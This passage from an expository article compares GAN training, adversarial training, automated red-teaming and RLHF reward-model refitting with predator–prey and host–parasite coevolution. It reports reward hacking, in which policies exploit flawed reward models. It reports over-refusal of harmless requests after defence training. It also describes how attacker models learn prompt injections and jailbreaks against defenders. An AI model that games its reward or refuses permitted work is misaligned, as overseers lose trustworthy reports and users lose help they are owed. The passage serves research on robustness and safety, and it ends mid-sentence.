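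For full-sized networks, the equivalent is a penalty on how steeply the discriminator's output changes when an image changes slightly. Researchers call it R1 when they apply it to real images and R2 when they apply it to generated ones. Mescheder and colleagues proved that either penalty is enough for convergence when training starts near the equilibrium, provided that the generator can match the data and certain other conditions hold. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the generator soon collapsed to a narrow range of images without a penalty, while R1 kept training stable.

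The Dirac-GAN is an extreme case because its data sit at a single point. Earlier work had shown that GANs can converge without a penalty if the data and the generator's outputs are spread over the whole space of possible images. Photographs probably don't fill that space, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like noise.

### Mode collapse

*Mode collapse* occurs when a generator comes to produce only a narrow range of outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of it in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", and advised against training the generator too much between updates of the discriminator. This is because a generator does best against an unchanging discriminator by producing only the image that the discriminator rates highest.

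Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained an ordinary generator on data that formed eight clusters of points in a circle. The generator put nearly all its output on one cluster until the discriminator learned to reject points there, then moved to another. It kept moving between clusters and never covered all eight at once.

To fix this, they calculated how the discriminator would change over its next few updates and trained the generator against the result. The generator then gains nothing by concentrating on one cluster, because the calculation already includes the discriminator's response. With ten steps, the generator quickly covered all eight clusters. The team also used images of three handwritten digits, which can form 1,000 combinations. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, ten steps raised the number of combinations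 produced from about 31 to 327. When it was half the generator's size, ten steps raised the number from 628 to 817, but a single step lowered it to 524.

Penalties on the discriminator's gradient may help for a similar reason. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) proposes adding a penalty to the generator's loss when the discriminator has a large gradient. A large gradient means the discriminator could quickly learn to reject the generator's current outputs, so the penalty favours generators that spread their outputs widely.

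### Common outputs and common prey

Training a generator against a discriminator resembles predation that falls most heavily on common prey. The optimal discriminator gives an output the rating a/(a + b), where a is the output's probability density in the real data and b is its density under the generator. The rating falls as the generator produces more of that output, which is negative frequency dependence. *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders* reports this kind of selection in the field, by wild birds that fed on models with and without a stripe down the back.

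In *Coevolutionary Neural Population Models*, Moran and Pollack (2018) treat the generator's outputs as a population whose fitness the discriminator determines. They trained one small network, rather than a GAN, to turn random numbers into strategies, which then played against each other. In a Hawk-Dove game whose stable mix was 7/12 hawks, the network reached that mix and stayed close to it. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the strategies never settle, they rose and fell in the order that the replicator equation predicts, but often with larger swings, and runs from the same starting mix ended differently. Gradient descent on a network can therefore imitate selection, but less reliably when there is no stable mix.

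Predators that concentrate on common prey usually preserve variety, whereas the competition between a GAN's generator and discriminator can destroy it. One reason is that prey are separate individuals, so when birds concentrate on dark moths, the pale ones go on breeding as before. A generator produces all its outputs from the same parameters, so an update that makes images of dogs more common can also remove its ability to produce cats. Keeping several generators should help, and *Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs* (2018) reports that populations of generators and discriminators escaped mode collapse in a simple model.

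*Host-Pathongen Co-evolution Inspired Algorithm Enables Robust GAN Training* (2020) notes that hosts seldom resist pathogens so well that coevolution stalls, while discriminators often become too good for the generator to learn from. It points out that two remedies used in GANs, random noise and imprecise matching, already occur in organisms.

The generator also receives more detailed feedback than a moth population does. A bird either eats a moth or misses it, whereas the discriminator's gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise an image's rating. Rarity alone gives a moth an advantage, but a rare image gets a high rating only if it is rarer among the generator's outputs than in the data. The best possible discriminator gives a rating of zero to an image that never occurs in the data.

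Mimicry is a closer parallel in this respect, because the prey has something to match. In *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes*, Leong, Imaizumi and colleagues (2025) compare the generator to butterflies whose wings evolved to look like leaves. They add that such evolution can increase or reduce the number of forms, and that it is unclear how far birds' eyesight has evolved in response.

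### Simpler and more stable GANs

Developers long kept GANs stable with poorly understood tricks. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) replaced these tricks with a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one, plus penalties on the discriminator's slope at both real and generated images. An ordinary discriminator may need only one boundary between real and generated images, and the generator can then push all its outputs just across that boundary. Comparing images in pairs effectively puts a boundary near every real image.

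With both penalties, a generator trained with their loss produced all 1,000 combinations of digits, while one trained with the classic loss produced 693. With R1 alone, training broke down under either loss. The theory guarantees convergence near the equilibrium, but training starts far from it, where a penalty at real images does little to control the discriminator's behaviour at generated ones.

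Researchers usually judge image generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images after an image-recognition network has processed them. A lower FID is better. On photographs of faces, Huang and colleagues' model scored 2.75, against 3.78 for the widely used StyleGAN2. On small ImageNet pictures, it scored 0.59 on a measure of variety, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models. They had not yet tested it on larger ImageNet pictures.

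*Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another source of instability. The GAN objective requires the right mix of images but does not determine which random input should produce which image. Suppose the data are the numbers −1 and +1, equally often. A generator could turn positive inputs into +1 and negative ones into −1, or do the reverse, and both would match the data perfectly. Lin and colleagues found that generators keep drifting among such solutions. They added a penalty on the distance between input and output, which would select the first solution in the example, and reduced its weight during training. In a standard transformer, FID after a short run was above 170 without this penalty and 54 with a suitable one.

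Larger transformers have brought further gains. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, found that simply enlarging the networks made training less stable, and corrected this partly by lowering the learning rate for wider networks. Their model is called GAT. In *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026), the same three researchers added a penalty that keeps the generator's intermediate images consistent with its final one, and named the result CAT. The table gives FIDs on ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels:

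| Model | Type | Passes through the network per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | Older GAN | 1 | 6.95 |
| Adversarial flow model | GAN with distance penalty | 1 | 2.38 |
| GAT | Transformer GAN | 1 | 2.18 |
| Adversarial flow model, 112 layers | GAN with distance penalty | 1 | 1.94 |
| CAT | Transformer GAN | 1 | 1.56 |
| W-Flow | Wasserstein gradient flow | 1 | 1.29 |
| RAE+DiT | Diffusion model | 500 | 1.13 |

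W-Flow comes from *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026). GANs are competitive again among one-pass models, but they do not lead. Huang and colleagues point out that a discriminator built on an ImageNet classifier can lower a generator's FID without making its images look better to people.

### Speeding up diffusion models

Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise in many steps, which is slow. In *adversarial distillation*, developers train a faster student model to do this in one or a few steps, while a discriminator compares the student's images with real ones or with those of the slow model. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), a survey, lists uses of the method in image generation, one-step video generation and sharpening low-resolution pictures.

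Most such methods combine the adversarial loss with others. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) used only the adversarial loss to turn SDXL, a text-to-image model, into a one-step generator. The generator's FID was 11.03, better than SDXL's 19.29, but the two models scored almost equally on two measures designed to predict human preference.

Their discriminator examines images through a frozen image-recognition network and receives a random mixture of that network's features. Developers normally choose this mixture once. With a fixed mixture, the student improved quickly, but then its quality fluctuated and slowly declined. The discriminator had learned differences that were visible only in the original mixture. It still separated real from generated images confidently, but when the researchers swapped in a new mixture, the gap between its average scores for the two fell from about 5 to about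 0.

Li and colleagues therefore drew a new mixture every 5,000 steps, which improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. A stricter slope penalty lowered it to 11.03. Two standard remedies for a discriminator that memorises its training images barely helped, with FIDs of 14.46 and 14.38. In this case, changing the student's loss more often improved training, and the slope penalty steadied it between changes.

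### What stays fixed and what moves

In an ordinary GAN, the real images, the formula for V and the equilibrium stay the same throughout training, but each network's current loss changes whenever the other network learns. At the equilibrium, the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. Different generators can satisfy this condition, as in the example with −1 and +1.

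The claim that AI training, unlike evolution, has a fixed loss is therefore wrong for the generator during training, though it is closer to true once training succeeds. If the networks converge, their losses stop changing, as selection does in a population that has reached a stable mix of hawks and doves. The generator's output distribution is then close to that of the data, as it would also be if the generator had been trained to minimize a fixed measure of the distance between the two.

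The generator's loss is a poor measure of its progress. An untrained discriminator gives every image a probability of about ½ of being real, and so does the best possible discriminator when the generator is perfect, so the loss can be the same at the start of training as at the end. Researchers instead measure progress by comparing the generated images with the real data, using a separate metric such as FID. This works because the real data don't change during training. Prey that evolve to match their surroundings may not have a fixed target. For example, the bark that peppered moths rest on darkened with soot and later became pale again.

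## Adversarial training and automated red-teaming

*Adversarial training*, like a GAN, has two opposing sides. An attacker looks for inputs that make a model fail, and developers train the model on those inputs. Tseng and colleagues did this with their Go program over nine rounds of attack and defence. Developers now do this on a large scale with language models, using another language model as the attacker.

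### Training against the worst case

Small changes to a picture can make a classifier fail, even when people can't see the difference. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that read 99.2% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white, accuracy fell to 6.4%. They wrote the goal of a more robust network as

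min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and δ is one of them. For each picture, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts θ to lower the average of these worst-case losses.

To find a damaging change, Mądry and colleagues started from a random one and repeatedly moved the pixels in the direction that raised the loss, cutting back any change that exceeded the limit. They then updated θ with an ordinary step of gradient descent on the altered pictures. The worst change depends on θ, so they had to repeat the search throughout training.

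A small example with invented losses shows why it is not enough to train on a fixed set of attacks. Suppose that there are two attacks, A and B, and that a model can learn one of three defences:

| Defence | Loss under A | Loss under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks A only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Blocks B only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Partly blocks both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A model trained only on attack A learns the first defence. If attackers switch to B and developers then train the model only on B, it learns the second defence and A works again. The min-max formula gives the third defence. Training on an even mix of A and B also gives the third defence, which is one reason to keep old attacks in the training data.

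Mądry and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting when they trained networks against an attacker that took only one large step. The attacker's altered pictures were so alike that the networks learned to recognise them but had no resistance to an attacker that took many small steps.

The worst-case column in the table depends only on the defence. So if the attacker always finds the worst permitted change, the defender minimises one fixed function, even though its training pictures keep changing. The same is true of a GAN's generator if it always faces the best possible discriminator. Mądry and colleagues' attacker seems to have come close to finding the worst change, because repeated searches from different starting points reached similar losses, and the defender's loss fell steadily during training. If an attacker finds only some of the weaknesses, the defender's current objective also depends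 on which ones the attacker has found so far.

The trained network read 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. For photographs of objects, accuracy was only 45.8% under attack. On ordinary photographs it was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after normal training. Very small networks gave every picture the same label. The protection also depended on the choice of S, since accuracy on digits dropped sharply once the changes were somewhat larger than those in training.

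### Attackers that learn

An attack on a language model can be any text, so there is no simple set S to search. Writing attacks to help developers find a model's weaknesses is called *red-teaming*. People can do this by hand, but in *automated red-teaming* a language model writes the attacks. Some attacks are *jailbreaks*, which are meant to get help that the developers have forbidden. Others are *prompt injections*, which are meant to make a model follow instructions it should ignore. A direct prompt injection comes from the user, while an indirect one is hidden in something the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email.

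*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes one way to train both an attacker and a defender. The attacker first trains against a frozen defender. The two then take turns learning, each for a set number of steps while the other stays frozen. Each attack gets a success score A between 0 and 1, and the defender's reward is 1 − A. A defender that refused every request would get the full reward, so the researchers also give it harmless requests and reward it for helping with them.

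### Self-RedTeam

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model simultaneously as attacker and defender in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts from 26,000 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites a request to disguise a harmful one or make a harmless one look suspicious, and the defender answers the rewritten version. A separate judge model then classifies whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

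One part of the reward is for avoiding harmful answers and another is for refusing only when appropriate. If each part is worth one point, the defender's rewards are:

| Request | Defender's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker receives the opposite reward for each outcome. It also gets a bonus for preserving the original request's intent, whether harmful or harmless. These scoring rules never change, but each role's current objective changes as the other improves.

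Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this game, the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where "safely" means that the judge rates the response as safe. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero. If some prompt led to a negative score for the defender, the attacker would use it, and the defender could then do better by refusing, so the pair would not be at an equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and in simple GANs the two learners can circle one instead.

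In the experiments, Liu and colleagues compared joint training with training only the defender on a fixed collection of attacks. The table shows results for a model with 14 billion parameters that had already had ordinary safety training. Both methods also included some training on normal conversations. The first four rows give the attack success rate, the share of attacks that made the model fail:

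| Test | Original model | Defender trained alone | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Joint training did better on three of the four attack tests and about equally well on the fourth. The defender that trained alone soon resisted nearly all its training attacks, but this resistance carried over less well to new ones. After joint training, an outside attack method that plans over several turns of conversation still succeeded in 66% of cases, down from 76%.

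A third version trained only the attacker, against a frozen defender. The attacker found one tactic that worked and used it in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% under joint training. The frozen defender never learned to resist this tactic, so the attacker lost nothing by repeating it. The attacker also increasingly changed the intention of the requests it was meant to disguise, so some of its apparent successes no longer made the original request.

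A changing defender was not enough to keep attacks varied. Liu and colleagues normally let the model reason privately before it attacked or answered. When they removed this step, training the attacker and defender together produced less varied attacks than training the attacker alone.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used the approach on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a red-teaming model of that name, which they trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. It specialises in prompt injection, and its training works as follows:

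1. Choose a task, such as browsing the web or writing code, and one of several defenders to carry it out.
2. Choose a goal for the attacker and a place where it may insert material, such as one web page or one email.
3. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender and revise them before it submits a final attack.
4. Check that the final attack is valid, and give the attacker no reward if it isn't.
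5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue with its task.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted the attack and completed the user's task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites. If the defender ignores an attack but does the user's task badly, neither side has succeeded.

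The validity checks are meant to keep an attacker from earning rewards by changing things a real attacker couldn't control. Programs and language models check, for example, whether an inserted tool result has the right format. In jailbreak tasks, they also reject requests that already contain the forbidden information, since an answer would give the user nothing new.

Wallace and colleagues studied how the attacker and defender change in controlled runs with a smaller defender. The attack success rate rose when the attacker found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker then switched to another approach. Attacks became more complex over the course of training. Defenders trained against a learning attacker were more robust on held-out tests than those trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could revise its drafts.

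OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that, after training, GPT-Red far outperformed human red-teamers in a test based on scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition. It found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a further test on the competition scenarios, which neither model had trained on, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives similar success rates from OpenAI's broader tests of indirect attacks, between 2.94% and 3.77% for the three versions of GPT-5.6. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against Sol, the largest version.

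These numbers leave out the other safeguards around a released product, so they make real attacks look easier than they are. But they may overstate how well GPT-5.6 resists new attackers, because it had trained on attacks from the same attacker. Tseng and colleagues' Go program usually beat earlier attackers from its own training, but a newly trained attacker could still beat it. Wallace and colleagues partly addressed this problem by holding back whole types of task and the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted between a little over 50% and 89% of these, depending on the test. GPT-Red was also trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so the results are weaker evidence about those.

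OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that continued training of this kind raised resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18. Astra improved less in a test with attacks from outside OpenAI. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra, about a threefold improvement. Astra had additional safeguards switched on in that test, so adversarial training may not account for all of the difference.

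### Saved attackers against saved defenders

Wallace and colleagues also kept copies of the attacker and defender from different stages of a smaller run and tested them against one another. This is a time-shift experiment, like those with frozen bacteria and phages. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender.

The result is consistent with escalation. Phages likewise did best against *Pseudomonas* from an earlier time than their own, whereas the parasites in the Belgian pond did best against water fleas of their own time. Tests across OpenAI's released models also suggest escalation. When Wallace and colleagues replayed some of GPT-Red's attacks against earlier GPT-5 models that it had not trained against, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often.

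Some of the attacker's improvement may come from practice alone, since an attacker new to red-teaming would get better even against a defender that never changed. But attackers trained against a fixed defender improved mainly against that defender and did worse against others, so the defender's changes probably helped make the attacker's skill more general.

The experiment covers one kind of task and a limited period of training. With longer training, escalation might give way to fluctuating selection, as it did in *Pseudomonas* and its phage.

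### How far the comparison with parasites goes

Parasites tend to adapt to common hosts. Similarly, when GPT-Red's developers used a single defender in early experiments, so that every "host" was the same, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The defender also gets more practice at resisting attacks that appear often in training, so an unfamiliar attack has an advantage until it too becomes common. This is negative frequency dependence, and it fits the rises and dips in the attack success rate. But the developers decide how often each defender appears, so one that resists attacks well doesn't become more common by leaving more offspring.

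To see how specific the attacks were, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders. When an attack worked on one defender, they tried it on the other eight. Some attacks worked on other defenders and some did not. This result fits neither the matching-allele model, in which each attack would work on only one type of defender, nor a simple gene-for-gene hierarchy, in which an attack that beat the most resistant defender would beat all the rest. The attacker had learned to test a defender for its particular weaknesses and choose an attack accordingly.

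A mixed population of hosts is often safer because a parasite that specialises in one type will fail on many of the hosts it meets. GPT-Red, however, could try drafts on each defender before attacking, so a mixture of defenders gave it a reason to learn many approaches. This made it a more dangerous attacker, as its developers wanted. They could then use its wide range of attacks to train a more robust model, so diversity among the defenders helped later models more than it helped the defenders.

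Resistance can have drawbacks for language models as well as for bacteria, because a model that resists jailbreaks may also refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested another training method, LLM-LAT, which nearly eliminated harmful answers from an 8-billion-parameter model but cut the share of harmless requests it answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. Self-RedTeam raised that share slightly, from 92.4% to 94.9%, but made the model refuse a few more of the harmless requests written to look suspicious.

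Better training can reduce the drawbacks of resistance. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities in GPT-5.6 and reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, despite resisting more attacks. Small drawbacks might help to explain why the saved attackers and defenders showed escalation, since *Pseudomonas* and its phage were also more likely to escalate when resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness only slightly. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying the penalty for over-refusal and repeating the time-shift experiment.

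### Control over the race

No one decides what counts as success for hosts and parasites, and a parasite benefits from anything that increases its number of offspring. In adversarial training, developers set the rewards for both attacker and defender, and can remove an unwanted strategy by changing them, as when they reward the defender for helping with harmless requests. They can also reject an attack that works in training but would be impossible in practice. Self-RedTeam uses the same parameters for attacker and defender, which has no obvious counterpart among hosts and parasites.

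Developers can keep old opponents too. GPT-Red trained against both earlier and current OpenAI models, and OpenAI tests new models on jailbreaks from previous rounds. Keeping old opponents makes models less likely to forget how to beat them, and most hosts in nature have no such archive. If GPT-Red and its defenders escalated more steadily than many natural pairs, the training method may be part of the reason.

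Finally, developers can stop one side from adapting. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to produce attacks for GPT-5.6, so those two models did not coevolve. GPT-Red did coevolve with the defenders in its own training, and successive red-teaming models and products coevolved more slowly. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders cannot use its skills.

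Once a model is in use, its developers lose much of this control. Its parameters usually stay the same between updates while outside attackers keep learning, much as attackers learned to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Every copy of the model has the same weaknesses. No validity check limits real attackers to one web page or email. Low failure rates offer limited protection against attackers who keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed 88% of the time.

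Developers therefore have to keep updating their defenses. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how it uses automated red-teaming to find and fix weaknesses in a deployed browser agent before outsiders exploit them. Each fix gives outside attackers a reason to look for another weakness, but OpenAI can train the next version only on attacks that it has discovered or that its own attackers can invent.

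## Reward models refitted during reinforcement learning

A proof checker or the rules of a game can score results the same way throughout training. No such rule can score advice or a summary, so chatbot developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the policy then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers can freeze the reward model or refit it on the policy's new answers, and each refit changes the policy's objective.

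### From comparisons to a reward

The method has three steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one.
2. Developers fit the reward model to many such comparisons.
3. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The second step usually relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula that turns scores into predicted preferences. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

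P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A gap of 2 predicts an 88% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The formula has the same shape as the Elo formula for chess, in which this gap corresponds to a lead of about 347 points. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 otherwise.

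For the third step, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the policy's reward for answer y to request x as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has raised an answer's probability from 1% to 10%, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model, in units called nats.

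### Over-optimising a frozen reward model

A frozen reward model gives the policy a constant but imperfect objective. If training continues too long, the scores it assigns keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. They fitted smaller reward models to its choices and trained policies on the smaller models' scores. The gold score first rose and then fell, following the curve

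R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 after 20 nats of drift and is back at zero after 148. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. The drift penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. They had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

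### A two-round example

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length, and an answer of L hundred words has a true quality of 4L − L². The best length is then 200 words. The starting model writes answers of 50 or 100 words, and people prefer the longer ones 78% of the time. A reward model trained only on these lengths may fit a straight line that rises by 2.5 points per hundred words. The policy's answers therefore get longer until the drift penalty stops the growth at 300 to 400 words.

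In the second round, people compare the new answers and prefer 300 words to 400 in 95% of cases. The table shows two ways to refit the reward model (only differences within a column matter):

| Length in words | True quality | First reward model | Refitted on all comparisons | Refitted on new comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 200 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 6 |
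| 300 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 400 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 | 0 |

A reward model trained on all the comparisons can fit a curve that peaks at 200 words, although nobody has yet compared an answer of that length. If it is trained on only the new ones, it may fit a line that keeps falling as answers get longer, and the next policy will write answers that are too short. A third round of comparisons would then favour longer answers again, so the policy could swing between too long and too short even though people's preferences never changed.

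### Why the reward changes

A refit can change the reward for three reasons:

- People's preferences are stable, but the reward model's estimate of them changes, as in the length example.
- People's preferences themselves change in response to what the policy writes.
- An adversary searches for the reward model's mistakes, and developers train the reward model to resist it.

### A changing estimate of stable preferences

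Reward models have been refitted during training since the start of modern reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games while people compared clips of their behaviour, each one or two seconds long. Throughout training, the researchers kept updating the policy, collecting comparisons and refitting the reward model. They noted that the reward could be "non-stationary" and chose learning methods that could cope with a changing reward.

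In another experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the goal from these early clips. The resulting player avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies went on endlessly.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied refitting to a chatbot, training a new model in each round. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained without the newer comparisons. The preferred chatbot also had about 20% more data and better training settings, but another test still favoured the newer data. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both this team and the developers of Meta's Llama 2 typically collected new comparisons every week. Llama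 2's developers also kept their original 1.5 million comparisons in the training data throughout.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of refitting. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final gold score should increase by b × d × log k. With the invented values above, four rounds would raise the score at 148 nats from zero to 6.8. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Because the gain grows with the logarithm of k, each extra round should help less than the one before.

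Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of refitting, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had drifted more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high drift, but gains flattened after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Reward models fitted to the comparisons from all rounds did best, as in the length example.

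Restarting the policy from the original model each round also helped. Policies that continued from the previous round failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. Policies that started from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters improved steadily on average, and a larger reward model helped them substantially. The best results came from restarted policies, so they are not a direct test of Gao and colleagues' formula, in which each round builds on the last.

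Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a given set of comparisons can take a policy. They found that the gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift in nats. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the policy can usefully drift twice as far, but the gain rises by only about 41%. Their theory assumes that developers choose what to compare without knowing anything about quality. Refitting breaks this assumption, because the policy's latest answers already reflect earlier comparisons, so it might achieve more with the same number.

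A Google DeepMind experiment suggests that refitting the reward model during training can reduce the number of comparisons needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons from a simulated rater, the policy matched one trained with 200,000 comparisons and a frozen reward model. The system also used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare, so refitting was not the only cause of the improvement. Policies trained with earlier continual-update methods had improved for a while and then become much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to the signal that reinforces each answer.

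Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, compared frozen and updated reward models by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 54.9% on five mathematics tests. With a frozen reward model, its accuracy fell to 38.9%, even as its rewards during training rose almost to the maximum. When they updated the reward model at every step, accuracy rose to 58.0%.

Each update paired an answer that a fixed, rule-based checker had accepted with a version that another model had altered to make it wrong. The checker missed over a third of correct answers, but 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. Training on the checker's verdicts alone gave a score of 57.5%, so most of the improvement may come from this outside check, much as checking by Python and Lean kept self-set problems useful. Updating the reward model closed loopholes that the policy could exploit, but the reward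 model's own overall accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout.

### When refitting repeats or reinforces mistakes

If preferences are stable, each time the policy exploits a mistake in the reward model, new comparisons count against that mistake. A reward model that can represent those preferences and keeps its old comparisons should therefore not cycle forever, though it can still oscillate for a while. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a simulated gardener that should water every tomato plant. The true reward counts only the first visit to each plant, but the clip with more visits to plants always won the comparisons, so the reward model learned to reward every visit. The gardener then stayed at a single plant. As new comparisons arrived, its true performance repeatedly fell and recovered.

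Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that refitting can entrench a mistake. The policy's outputs determine which data the next reward model trains on, so the policy affects its own future rewards. They split the gradient of the policy's long-run reward into the usual part, which treats the reward model as fixed, and a "steering" part, which accounts for how today's outputs will change it. Training on both parts would lead the policy to avoid outputs that the reward model overrates, since the next refit would lower their scores. Ordinary training leaves out the steering part, so the policy exploits whatever the current reward model overrates.

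In their small-scale tests, this was especially likely to end badly when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. If the reward model in the length example could learn only straight lines, no number of comparisons would lead it to score 200 words highest. Gauthier and colleagues report that a penalty based on the missing part prevented the collapse in simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter language model.

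Models can also replace human raters, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without an outside standard may converge on the same shortcuts. The solvers that earned full reward for consistent but wrong answers had the same problem. *EvoRS* (2026), which revises the whole reward system in response to the policy's outputs, therefore compares proposed revisions before adopting them.

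### Preferences that respond to the outputs

Stephen Fowler, who has written about whether evolution counts as an optimiser, gives an example he calls contrived, in which readers prefer lighter prose after dense scientific jargon and more formal prose after something light. Even a reward model that is always accurate has to change its scores here, because the readers' preferences change.

Suppose that a share p of the policy's latest answers use jargon, and that readers then score jargon higher than light prose by 2(1 − 2p). After seeing nothing but jargon, 88% of them choose light prose. In each round, developers refit the reward model on the latest comparisons and train the policy again from a starting model that uses both styles equally. With the drift penalty, the best policy uses jargon with probability

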